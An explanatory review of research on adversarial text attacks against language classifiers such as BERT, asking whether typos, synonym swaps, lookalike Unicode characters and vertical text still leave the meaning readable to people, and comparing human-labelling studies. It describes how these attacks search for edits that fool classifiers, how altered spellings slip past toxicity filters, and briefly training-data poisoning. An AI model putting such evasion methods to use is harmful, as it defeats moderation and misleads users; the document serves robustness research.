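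A collision changes the true label only if the new word makes enough sense in the sentence that readers don't mentally correct it. Many people will read "griping" in "a griping thriller" as a misspelled "gripping", but they have no reason to correct "an immoral film". The new word must also carry enough of the review's sentiment that the rest doesn't outweigh it. In the "beautiful" review, "triumph" would keep the verdict positive almost regardless of changes to the other words.

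An attack doesn't pick its typos at random, though. Against a model that looks up whole words, it may favour typos that spell other real words. Such a model treats every permitted misspelling of "friend" as the same unknown word, except "fiend" and "fried". If the unknown word doesn't change the model's answer, the attack has only those two left to try, and "fiend" may well push a positive review towards negative.

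BERT gives the attack many more harmless options, because one non-word can fool it where another fails. A single edit changed BERT's label on about half of the reviews it had classified correctly. The search stops at the first edit that works, and non-words greatly outnumber real words, so it will usually reach a successful non-word before it reaches a collision. If no single edit works, the search keeps the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most, and a real word with the opposite sentiment is a strong candidate. Reviews that needed two edits may therefore contain more collisions than reviews that needed one, but Pruthi and colleagues do not separate the two groups.

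A dictionary check would easily remove the problem. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes attacks on translation systems, accepts a letter swap only if the result is not in the model's vocabulary. Otherwise, it repeats the word's last letter. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a similar restriction in other work, but lists it as a way to make attacks more effective.

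### Whether software can recover the words

The defence in the 2019 paper gives some indirect evidence about readability. It is a separate program that processes the review before the classifier does and predicts which word the writer intended. It bases each prediction on the word's first and last letters, the letters between them regardless of order, and the surrounding words. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews that they had damaged with the same four kinds of edit.

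They then tested it on reviews with a typo in every eligible word, many more typos than the attack adds. The best version got 6.9 of every 100 words wrong, partly because some words were missing from its main training reviews. In an example from Pruthi and colleagues' code guide, the program turns "nicset atcing I have ever witsesed" into "nicest acting i have ever witnessed". A small program can do this from the spelling and context, so the damaged text must still contain enough information to identify most of the words, and a fluent reader can probably use it too.

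The evidence that people can still read the altered words is weakest for swaps, even though the defence handles swaps best. The program ignores the order of inner letters, so it treats "beuatiful" and "beautiful" as the same input. With the most robust version in place, BERT therefore scored 88.3% both before and after an attack that used only swaps, and it would have done so whether or not people could read the words. "Sacred" and "scared" are also the same input, so the program has to use context to choose between them.

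With the defence, BERT was 75% accurate after any one edit, but this figure is a poor measure of how many words were recoverable. The version of the defence that achieved it replaces every word it cannot identify with "a", which protects the classifier by discarding the word. Another version recovered more words, but BERT's accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 73%.

Later attacks beat the defence. Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word and reduced the accuracy of a defended BERT to 53.2% on the same kind of reviews. They also point out that some typos have no single correct repair, such as "aut", which could come from "at" or "aunt". Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, used a stronger search that could make up to ten edits. It fooled the defended classifier on 70% of reviews under restrictions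 much like those of 2019, and on all of them without those restrictions. These software failures do not show that readers would fail on the same texts.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also argue that, although the restrictions are meant to keep each word readable, a review can keep its sentiment even if one of its words becomes unreadable. An attacker who only needs to preserve the label could therefore change first letters, add spaces or damage short words. The figure of 48 out of 50 does not apply to these edits, because the 2019 readers saw none of them.

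## Readers' labels in studies published with new attacks

Like Pruthi and colleagues, many researchers who publish a new attack have readers check some of its output, and some describe the readers' task more fully. In these studies, typos rarely changed the label readers gave, while word swaps changed it more often, especially in short texts.

### Edits that leave the words in place

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, ran the largest check. Their attack finds the words that most affect a classifier's output and tries five edits on each: inserting a space, dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a lookalike symbol or the character on a nearby key, and replacing the whole word with one that occurs in similar contexts. It keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most, working word by word until the classifier errs.

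The check used 500 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and 500 unaltered ones. Some were long film reviews from IMDB, and the others were Wikipedia comments that the dataset's builders had labelled as toxic or not. The readers were 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Three workers labelled each text without being told its original label, and nobody labelled more than 20. The workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. In both groups, almost all the wrong answers were for a few ambiguously worded texts.

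With 500 texts in each group, the edits are unlikely to have lowered readers' accuracy by more than about three percentage points. But the meaning was easy to preserve in this attack, because a 200-word film review usually gives its verdict more than once. When Li and colleagues attacked commercial services, the program also replaced whole words less often than it made most of its other edits, so the readers probably saw mainly character edits. The results do not show readers' accuracy separately for each type of edit.

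Short reviews are harder to label even when unaltered. In *VertAttack*, Rusert (2024) tested an attack that writes important words vertically, one letter to a line. People can read these words, but a classifier that processes text from left to right receives only scattered letters. Rusert showed Mechanical Turk workers 100 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as images, without telling them to look for vertical words. Three workers labelled each review, and the majority label was correct for 77% of the altered reviews and 81% of the originals, so the attack probably accounts for only a few of the wrong labels.

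Rusert then made the attack harder to undo by scattering random letters in some of the blank space around the vertical words. The majority label was right for only 47% of these reviews, about the same as guessing. Rusert still counts this version as readable because, for 83% of the reviews, at least one of the three workers chose the correct label. If all three had guessed at random between two labels, at least one would have been right 87.5% of the time.

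The workers' individual answers also show that the plain vertical version of the attack kept most labels intact, while adding random letters made the reviews almost impossible to label. Rusert reports the share of reviews that at least one, at least two and all three workers labeled correctly. The average of these three shares is a single worker's accuracy, which was 75% for the originals, 72% for the plain vertical version and 51% with the random letters added.

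### Replacing words

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) built several safeguards into TextFooler, the synonym attack that produced the "sappy motorbike". For each word, the attack considers up to 50 candidates that are close to the original in a table of word meanings. It discards any that are a different part of speech or that lower an automatic score of sentence similarity too far.

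Jin and colleagues tested their attack's output on 100 short film reviews and 100 entailment problems, in which the reader decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, two volunteers labelled the original and altered sentences in a shuffled mix. The volunteers were native English speakers with a university education and had passed a trial batch. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the entailment problems. Jin and colleagues do not report how often the volunteers disagreed about unedited sentences, so it is unknown how many of the mismatches the attack caused.

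The volunteers also compared each altered sentence with its original. Jin and colleagues scored "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the entailment problems. An average of 0.91 could mean that readers found 91% of the sentences similar and the rest dissimilar, or 82% similar and the rest ambiguous. Grammar scores fell slightly, from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for the entailment problems. These are good results for a synonym attack, but other researchers got less favourable results when they later showed TextFooler's output to new readers.

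A small change of meaning is more likely to alter the correct answer in entailment than in sentiment classification. Jin and colleagues give the example of a kid in a red hat who is running. It follows that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running", because the kid might be a boy. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review would rarely change whether the review is positive or negative.

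The share of words that an attack replaces also seems to matter. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) presents an attack that takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database and chooses the ones that move a text fastest towards the point where the classifier changes its answer. The study tested it on IMDB reviews and on short news items to be labelled as world news, sport, business or science and technology. For each kind of text, five Mechanical Turk workers labelled 100 altered texts and their originals, and the majority label counted as the answer. Accuracy on the film reviews was 92% for the originals and 90% for the altered texts. On the news items it fell from 90% to 81%.

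The drop may be larger for news because the attack replaced about 15% of the words in the news items, compared with about 3% in the film reviews. Another reason may be that Meng and Wattenhofer counted a news item as wrong when its five workers produced no majority, which can easily happen with four topics to choose from. The samples are also small, so if we treat the altered and original texts as separate samples, the true loss on news could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 20 points.

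Meng and Wattenhofer added a control that the other studies lack. They asked workers to rate how similar each altered text was to its original, from 1 to 5, and included some pairs of identical texts. The identical news items scored 4.96, but the identical film reviews scored only 4.13, evidently because the workers had not compared the long reviews very closely. The altered film reviews scored 3.40, which is 0.73 points below the identical ones, and the altered news items scored 3.29, which is 1.67 points below. The edits therefore lowered the ratings more for news than for film reviews, although the altered texts had similar scores.

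More recent checks are no more thorough. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present a synonym attack that needs relatively few attempts to fool a model. They altered 50 short film reviews and 50 IMDB reviews with their own attack and four rivals, then asked ten volunteers to label the results. With LBA, the volunteers were right 90.6% of the time on the IMDB reviews, where it changed about 4% of the words, and 70.4% of the time on the short reviews, where it changed about 12%. With the rival attacks, they were right between 62.8% and 67.5% of the time on the short reviews.

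Guo and colleagues say these figures confirm that LBA preserves the original meaning. The figure for the short reviews is hard to interpret because they report no human labels for the unedited texts. Rusert's workers were individually right about 75% of the time on unedited short reviews. If the ten volunteers were no better than that, LBA did little harm, but if they matched the 89% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found with other texts and readers, it lowered their accuracy by almost 20 points. Guo and colleagues' main judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which they did test on unedited texts. It labelled 91.5% of the unedited short reviews correctly, but only 66.2% of those altered by LBA when the attack was allowed fewer attempts. This suggests that the edits did remove some of the meaning, unless they caused GPT-4o to mislabel reviews whose meaning was intact.

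The lowest rate of preserved meaning comes from a competition, where the attack's developers did not run the human evaluation. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that replaces or deletes words and fools classifiers more than 99% of the time. Human judges found that only 7% of its sampled texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

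This test is stricter than asking for a label, and all the sampled texts came from a fact-checking task, where changing one word can make a claim false. Even so, 7% is very low. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the attack chooses replacements. It uses a language model to find words that fit the gap, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. They attribute much of the nonsense to the deletions.

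### Asking whether an edit flipped the sentiment

In the studies above, readers usually labelled each text as a whole. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, asked about the edits instead. They showed 60 volunteers restaurant reviews from Yelp beside altered versions, with the changes in bold and the original sentiment stated. The volunteers said whether any change flipped the sentiment of the part it replaced. Each altered review got six answers.

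The study covered 100 reviews and three attacks. Lei and colleagues' own attack, PLAT, replaces phrases and includes a filter meant to protect the label. The filter uses language models trained separately on positive and negative reviews. If the original review is positive, the filter rejects any new phrase to which the model trained on negative reviews assigns a higher probability than the model trained on positive ones. The other two attacks, CLARE and MAYA, rely on general measures of similarity. The volunteers judged the label unchanged in 77.1% of cases for PLAT, 53.5% for MAYA and 49.8% for CLARE.

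These figures are far below the 90% or more that many labelling studies report, partly because of the question the volunteers were asked. One Yelp reviewer wrote that the quality of the food had "really plummeted" and ended by calling the chowder "watery and gross". CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared". A volunteer should say that this edit flips the sentiment of the phrase, but someone labelling the whole review could still reasonably call it negative. The question may also have made volunteers more likely to see flips, because they knew what to look for. An attack can therefore do badly on this question even if most of the texts it edits keep their true labels.

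All three attacks fooled the classifier on 97% or 98% of the reviews. Multiplying those rates by the share of cases without a flip in readers' labels gives corrected success rates of about 76% for PLAT, 52% for MAYA and 48% for CLARE. These corrected rates are probably too low, for the reason just given, but the gap between PLAT and the others is large. In a separate task, however, the volunteers judged that fewer than 40% of the altered reviews from each attack, including PLAT, still meant the same thing as the original.

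### Whether readers notice the edits

Some studies also ask whether readers can spot the changes. This is a poor measure of understanding, because a reader may notice the typo in "beuatiful" and still know what it means, or read "scared" without noticing that the attack replaced "sacred".

The workers in Li and colleagues' study marked suspicious words as they labelled the texts. They found 30.1% of the adversarial edits and 38.0% of the mistakes already in the texts. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and whole-word replacements the hardest. The workers often caught a zero in place of the letter "o", but seldom a "1" in place of an "l". They missed most of the edits but still labelled nearly all the texts correctly. The result doesn't show whether they read the edited words correctly or skipped them.

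*Adv-BERT* tests only whether readers notice typos. Ten people looked at 100 film-review sentences for three seconds each and reported whether they saw a typo. The typos were either in the words that most affected BERT's answer or in those that least affected it. With one typo per sentence, people noticed an average of 15.9 typos in the most influential words and 19.8 in the least influential. With five typos per sentence, they spotted a problem in an average of 18.8 sentences when the typos were in the most influential words and 41.3 when they were in the least influential.

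The typos that people noticed least reduced BERT's accuracy the most. A single typo in an influential word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in an uninfluential word cut it only to 91.7%. The researchers suggest that typos in uninfluential words often fell in very common words, where a mistake looks odd. One sentence began "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", where the typo is easy to notice but the meaning is still clear. At five typos, part of the difference in how much people noticed may be because the program could alter the same word more than once, so five typos in influential words may have changed fewer than five words.

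The time limit is another reason not to treat these figures as measuring comprehension. The Durham students in the eye-tracking experiment normally read about 13 words in three seconds, and the reviews in this collection average about 20. At that speed, many people in the *Adv-BERT* test probably never reached some of the typos, and nobody asked them what the sentences said.

Recent papers have continued to test whether readers notice the changes. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on language models that review scientific papers. People with experience of academic writing tried to tell which papers an attacker had altered, and then to find the altered paragraph in a paper they knew had been altered. Synonym swaps were hard to find even then. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), at least 15 people in each of seven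 languages judged whether the typos in a text looked natural. The more typos a text had, the less natural they found it. Neither task shows whether a typo or synonym changed the correct answer.

### How much these checks can settle

The table compares the seven main studies. Percentages refer to altered texts unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Altered texts | Readers | Task | Unedited control | Result |
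|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (TextBugger) | 500 reviews and comments | 297 paid workers, three per text | Label the text | 500 texts | 94.9% correct, against 95.5% for the control |
| Jin and colleagues (TextFooler) | 100 short reviews, 100 entailment problems | Two volunteers per task | Label both versions | Originals labelled, but accuracy not reported | Labels agreed for 92% and 85% |
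| Meng and Wattenhofer | 100 film reviews, 100 news items | Paid workers, five per text | Label the text | The same texts | 90% against 92% (reviews), 81% against 90% (news) |
| Lei and colleagues (PLAT) | 100 reviews for each of three attacks | 60 volunteers, six per text | Say whether an edit flips the sentiment | None | No flip in 77.1% for PLAT |
| Rusert (VertAttack) | 100 short reviews | Paid workers, three per text | Label the text | The same texts | 77% against 81% |
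| Guo and colleagues (LBA) | 50 short and 50 long reviews for each of five attacks | Ten volunteers | Label the text | None | 70.4% (short) and 90.6% (long) for LBA |
| *Adv-BERT* | 100 sentences | Ten people | Spot typos in three seconds | None | 15.9 to 20.0 sentences noticed with one typo |

In every study, the researchers tested their own method. Most used 100 or fewer altered texts of each kind, and only Lei's and Guo's teams also had readers judge rival attacks. Both teams found that their own attack kept the label best. That may well be true, since both designed their attacks with quality in mind, but researchers who test their own attacks also choose the datasets, the settings and the question. Most of the texts were film and restaurant reviews labelled by sentiment, which is one of the easier labels to preserve.

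In most of the samples, readers still gave most texts their original labels, which is enough for some purposes. Researchers who publish attacks seldom argue explicitly that a small check is enough, but Rusert comes close by comparing the workers' 77% accuracy with the classifiers' 7% to 26% under the same attack. With 100 reviews, the workers' true accuracy could be as low as 68%, but that is still far above the classifiers', so a larger study could hardly change the conclusion that people label these texts much more accurately than the classifiers do.

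The same reasoning applies to TextFooler, which cut one older classifier's accuracy on short reviews from 80.7% to 3.1%, a drop of 77.6 points. If 92% of the altered reviews kept their label, about 71 of those points were real errors. If the true share was only 85%, roughly the lowest figure compatible with 92 out of 100, real errors still made up 66 points, so the sample was large enough to show that the classifier was fragile.

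The argument is weaker for a model that resists the attack. Suppose an attack can find an edit that changes the correct label for 5 of every 100 reviews, whichever classifier it faces. Those 5 could be half of the apparent errors if the attack fools the classifier on only 10 reviews, but no more than about 6% if it fools the classifier on 80. Because the share of changed labels depends on the model under attack, checking only the reviews from the easily fooled classifier would not reveal the problem.

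Recent work shows signs of this problem. Of the BeamAttack texts that the competition's judges read, 96% came from attacks on a classifier trained to withstand such edits. Guo and colleagues used LBA to attack both GPT-4o and BERT, and it had to change more words to fool GPT-4o. In short reviews, it changed about 20% of the words for GPT-4o and 14% for BERT, under the same limit on attempts. In longer Yelp reviews, it changed 22% and 8%. The ten volunteers saw only texts that LBA had made to fool BERT, so their labels are weak evidence about whether the more heavily edited texts made to fool GPT-4o keep their meaning.

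Wrong labels can also cause problems when researchers reuse the altered texts. To make BERT more robust, Jin and colleagues retrained it on TextFooler's output, giving each altered sentence its original label. If their volunteers' answers are a guide, up to 15% of the entailment examples had the wrong label. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes a related problem in attacks that plant altered texts in a model's training data. Readers labelled 20 texts from each of ten such attacks, along with clean texts as a control. For some rival attacks, the sentiment that readers saw no longer matched the label, which had made those attacks look more effective than they were.

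## Whether readers can recover words written with lookalike characters

A reader who labels a review's sentiment correctly may have skipped the altered words, so researchers can also ask what the text says. In a recovery test, readers see only the altered text and type what they think the original was. In a legibility test, they look at one altered word and say whether they can read it. The two main studies of this kind both concern lookalike characters.

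Reading research gives some reason to expect that people can recover words written with lookalike characters. *Breaking the boundaries* describes a masked-priming experiment in which a brief flash of "M4T3R14L" helped people recognise the word MATERIAL faster. But that prime keeps half the word's letters and replaces the rest with familiar digits. Attacks can replace nearly every letter, often with symbols most readers have never seen.

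### Retyping altered sentences

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built an attack called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". It replaces each character in a text with probability p, without using the model under attack. The replacements can come from three sets of lookalikes, all taken from Unicode, the standard that gives a number and a name to the characters of the world's scripts.

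| Set | How the lookalikes qualify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The researchers picked one accented version of each letter by hand | "ĉ" for "c" |
| Description-based | The character's official name mentions the same letter in the same case | "à" for "a", but also the Cyrillic "и" for "i" |
| Image-based | A small picture of the character closely matches a picture of the original, pixel by pixel | "b" for "h" |

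Six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, retyped altered sentences. For the two harder sets, p was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Each condition had between 60 and 120 sentences, and nobody saw more than 20 from the same condition. Eger and colleagues scored each answer r against the original sentence s by normalised edit distance:

error = d(r, s) / max(|r|, |s|)

Here d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other, and the bars stand for length. The average error is roughly the share of characters that readers got wrong.

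Readers recovered at least 93% of the characters in every condition. Their error rate rose steadily with p for both harder sets, and the image-based lookalikes caused more errors than the description-based ones. With the easy set, readers did almost as well as on unaltered text, and raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 made almost no difference.

Readers copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, which served as a control, exactly, because they made spelling mistakes or typed the wrong kind of quotation mark. They retyped 75% of the easy sentences exactly, so the errors there can't all be blamed on the accents. With so few sentences, each percentage could be off by about ten points either way, so the small difference doesn't show that accents make text easier to copy. The error per character was slightly higher for the easy sentences, perhaps because they happened to contain more quotation marks.

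If readers recover 93% of characters and their errors are independent, they would get every letter right in only about 70% of five-letter words (0.93 to the fifth power). The true share is probably higher, because a reader who misreads a word tends to get several of its letters wrong at once, so the same number of errors affects fewer words.

Numbers were especially hard to recover. A reader can recognise "wòřkếrs" from a few clear letters because no other English word fits. But any string of digits is a possible number, so the neighbouring digits don't help to identify an unclear one, and the rest of the sentence seldom does. In one of Eger and colleagues' examples, a shutdown affects 3,000 workers and will cut output by about 4,320 cars, but the altered figures can be read as 3,080 and 4,370. Only the image-based set replaces digits and punctuation, which partly explains why it was the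 hardest.

The experiment also helps to rule out illegibility as the reason the models failed. With 40% of the characters replaced, three programs that identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech fell below 60% of their normal score. Their scores fell by almost the same amount with the easy set as with the description-based one, although people found the easy set much simpler to read. These programs are old, but they failed on text that readers could copy almost perfectly.

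The test is less informative about attacks aimed at particular words. The sentences readers saw came from a collection used for grammatical analysis, and VIPER altered them at random. When Eger and colleagues used VIPER on abusive comments, 55% of the attacks that lowered the classifier's toxicity score had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms, but the recovery score gives such words no extra weight.

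Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020) say in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* that people can read their altered texts, but their three volunteers only judged whether single characters looked alike. They accepted 572 of VIPER's image-based lookalikes for the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. VIPER considers up to 20 for each letter, so they may have rejected nearly half. Yet Eger and colleagues' readers recovered most of the text written with that set, presumably because the surrounding letters and words helped. Judgements of single characters can evidently underestimate how readable whole sentences are, but they can also overestimate it, since a "b" may look much like an "h" and still turn "heat" into "beat".

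### Judging single words

Pruthi and Dhingra, who co-wrote the 2019 typo paper, later helped to study legibility directly in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023). The paper observes that many attacks, including the 2019 typo attack, rely on intuition to keep text legible. Its dataset of readers' judgements is called LEGIT, short for "legibility tests".

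The study started with 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. For each altered version, a program set the fraction of letters to replace and how close the lookalikes should be. In the first round, it replaced about half the letters on average, typically with roughly the 25th most similar symbol. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two altered versions of the same word side by side, with the original hidden. They could choose either version, call both equally legible or call both illegible. Choosing one version counted as evidence that it was legible, but not as evidence about whether the other was.

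Randomly generated pairs are often too easy, with one version plainly readable and the other unreadable. Seth and colleagues therefore collected the answers in three rounds, using each round to make the next one harder. They made the settings for the two versions more alike, so workers had to make finer distinctions near the limit of legibility. As a result, the dataset does not show what share of ordinary lookalike edits people can read.

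The final answers came from 150 workers. Seth and colleagues excluded another 686 who failed the first quality check, many of whom appeared to be clicking at random. But the check compared workers' answers with the researchers' own, so it may also have excluded some honest workers who found the words harder to read than the researchers did.

Three workers judged each pair in the test set. All three gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, and at least two did for 92.7%. If the workers had chosen at random among the four answers, at least two would have matched 62.5% of the time, so the 92.7% overstates how much they agreed. All three would have matched only about 6% of the time, so 49.1% is well above chance. Some of the disagreement was probably about preference. If one worker picks the left version and another calls the two equally legible, both have said that they can read the left one.

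Seth and colleagues then trained software to predict these judgements. They built their best model by adapting a program that reads text in images. Of the words this model labelled legible, 91.4% were, and it found 89.5% of all the legible words. Together these figures give an F1 score of 0.905, where 1 would be perfect. The model did worse where workers disagreed, scoring 0.85 on words from pairs where only two of the three workers agreed and 0.96 where all three did.

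The number of replaced letters and the rank of the lookalikes predicted legibility poorly. A formula based on only these two settings had an F1 score of 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 from calling every word legible. Among words with more than 40% of their letters replaced, the formula scored 0.256, compared with 0.726 for the best model. The specific substitutions matter more. A word is easy to read with every "o" changed to a zero, but one strange symbol can make a letter unrecognizable. Limiting only the number of changed characters therefore gives an attack weak control over legibility, at least when the replacements vary this much. LEGIT contains no dropped, added or swapped letters, so it does not test whether this also holds for typos.

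How well software deciphers altered words does not directly measure how well people can read them either. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, often failed to recover words that the workers had marked as legible. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which language models can answer questions using compressed text that people find hard to read.

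### Why isolated words can mislead in both directions

The LEGIT workers saw words without sentences. Seth and colleagues argue that the results are a lower bound on legibility, because a reader who can make out a word alone should also be able to read it in a sentence, where the context helps. The workers also typically spent about two seconds on a pair, and with more time they might have deciphered words they called illegible.

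But the lower bound holds only if workers who answered "I can read it" had read the right word, and nobody asked them to type it. Seth and colleagues give the example of "man" altered to "ban". A worker who does not know the original calls the word legible, though the original meaning is lost. Seth and colleagues left out words of three letters or fewer because these are the most likely to turn into other words. It can also happen to longer words, as when "heat" becomes "beat", and context does not always reveal the mistake.

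Seeing two versions of a word at once may also have made it look more legible to workers than it would to someone who sees only one version in a comment. If the first half of a word is unreadable in one version and the second half is unreadable in the other, a worker can combine them and then feel able to read both.

A retyping test avoids the problem of "man" and "ban", since a reader who types "ban" has made a visible error. But its score does not directly measure whether the label is preserved. Readers can miss several words of a review and still get its sentiment right, while a reader who mistakes "now" for "not" in "The film is now worth seeing" has recovered 27 of its 28 characters and will give the opposite label. Similarly, a reader who gets one digit wrong in each figure of the shutdown sentence has recovered about 97% of the characters but could easily give the wrong answer when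 asked how many workers the shutdown affects.

If a reader recovers the original sentence exactly, that is good evidence that its label still applies to the altered version. Partial recovery is hard to interpret without knowing which words the reader missed, so a recovery rate such as 93% cannot be used to correct an attack's success rate.

### Spellings that people use online

People also alter spellings in text meant for other people, sometimes to get past a filter and sometimes for emphasis or as a joke. *Data interference* (2025) notes that lookalike characters are widely used on social media. Writers presumably keep using a spelling only if enough of their readers understand it, so this wide use is indirect evidence that people can read the altered words.

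Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from real posts, comments and search queries for *Perturbations in the Wild*. They also took the spellings that published attacks produce for offensive words and checked how many occur in real comments. On Reddit, they counted a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in online news comments |
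|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% |

VIPER's figures are very low, but they don't contradict its recovery experiment, because rarity may make a spelling look suspicious without making it hard to read. Most people cannot easily type VIPER's symbols, and Eger and colleagues expected such edits to become more common once they were easier to enter.

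Le and colleagues also built an attack that uses only spellings they had found in real text. They showed readers an abusive comment with two altered versions that had both fooled BERT, one from their attack and one from TextBugger, and asked which better preserved the meaning. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 0.82 in favour of Le and colleagues' attack, and professional annotators averaged 0.75. TextBugger had sometimes turned a word into a different real word, such as "dumb" into "dub" or "garbage" into "garage". The scores compare the two attacks but do not measure how often readers understood either one, and the readers could see the original comment.

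A spelling that works in one comment may fail in another. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) used a program to insert real users' spellings into other people's comments. Five workers compared each altered sentence with its clean version and rated whether the new spelling could replace the old. After sentences where workers had failed to locate the altered word were discarded, 1,339 of the remaining 1,707 (78.4%) passed. The pass rate was highest, at 88.8%, for capitals that spell out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans". Workers rejected more than 30% of the sentences with special characters and more than 30% of those with missing letters. The workers already knew the intended word, and the question asked about both similarity of meaning and the ability to evade a filter, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that they would have misread the word.

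Outsiders may understand much less than these workers did. Ye and colleagues point out that non-native speakers may be unable to connect an altered spelling with the original word. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) argue in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that how far writers can alter their wording and still be understood depends on the background they share with their readers. A spelling that is obvious to a forum's regular members may therefore mean nothing to a new moderator or a worker paid to label comments.

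### Displays and screen readers

Legibility also depends on how the text is displayed. Seth and colleagues displayed every word in the same font because a character can look different in another. Size can matter even more. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten people typed the words they saw in 300 images, each containing one text drawn in outline and another in shading. They read 99.7% of the outlined texts correctly at 512 by 512 pixels but none at 64 by 64, where they still read 98.7% of the shaded texts.

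Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that speaks text aloud. It works from character codes, so a symbol's resemblance to a letter may not help. Roselli (2025), in *Don't Use Fake Bold or Italic in Social Media*, tested six combinations of screen reader and browser on a post in which mathematical symbols imitated bold and italic letters. Four skipped the imitation words. JAWS, one of the two most popular screen readers, announced every letter separately with its case and style. Only TalkBack, on Android, read the words normally. A braille display user commented that the symbols appeared as question marks or as long codes, each taking up eight of the 40 cells on a typical display.

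The disability charity Scope warns that decorative characters cause problems for other disabled readers too. Roselli's results apply to mathematical symbols, and screen readers may handle VIPER's accented letters differently. But if the software skips the "not" in "do not eat the shrimp", the listener hears an instruction to eat it, even though a sighted reader can still read the warning.

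## Independent studies that re-test published attacks on readers

Several groups have run other researchers' published attacks, mostly word swaps, and shown the altered texts to new readers. When TextFooler had altered a text, readers usually still gave it the original label but often doubted that it kept its meaning. For some other attacks, readers gave a large share of the altered texts a different label.

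### Whether synonym attacks keep the meaning

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older genetic attack, which keeps a pool of altered versions of a text and recombines the most promising ones until one fools the classifier. For each attack and review dataset, ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each of 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an attack should average at least 4 ("agree").

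TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. TextFooler scored highest on long film reviews from IMDB (3.41) and lowest on Yelp reviews (3.05), so it fell below the threshold on every dataset. One of its edits changed "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue" to a story "pompous enough to leave the screen sizzling with plots".

These averages don't show what share of the texts kept their meaning. The workers also disagreed, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

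### Holding the attack to a stricter standard

Morris and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if TextFooler's safeguards against bad substitutes were stricter. The attack represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and compares two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. TextFooler accepts substitutes with a cosine of at least 0.5.

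To find a better cut-off for word similarity, the researchers asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose 0.9 based on their answers. They then generated texts with five different minimum scores for sentence similarity and had people rate 100 texts at each score. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the meaning had survived. The retuned attack uses both cut-offs and rejects any edit that adds an error detected by LanguageTool, a grammar checker.

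| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment problems (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Entailment problems (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

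The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The cut-off for words caused most of the fall. Removing it raised the retuned attack's success rate on the short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by only one percentage point.

A more thorough search hardly raised the success rate. With the strict cut-offs in place, the genetic attack's search method fooled BERT on 12.0% of the short reviews, although it queried the model about 4,400 times per review, compared with 27 for TextFooler's method. TextFooler had reported more successes than the genetic attack because it accepted worse substitutes, but under equal constraints its search method found fewer.

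A strict cut-off also rejects acceptable edits, so these results don't show that 76 of every 100 short reviews lost their meaning under the original settings. For one negative review, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Most readers would probably accept that change, but the retuned attack found no edit for the review. The 10.6% is the success rate of one cautious attack, and BERT may well misclassify many other rewordings that people would consider fair.

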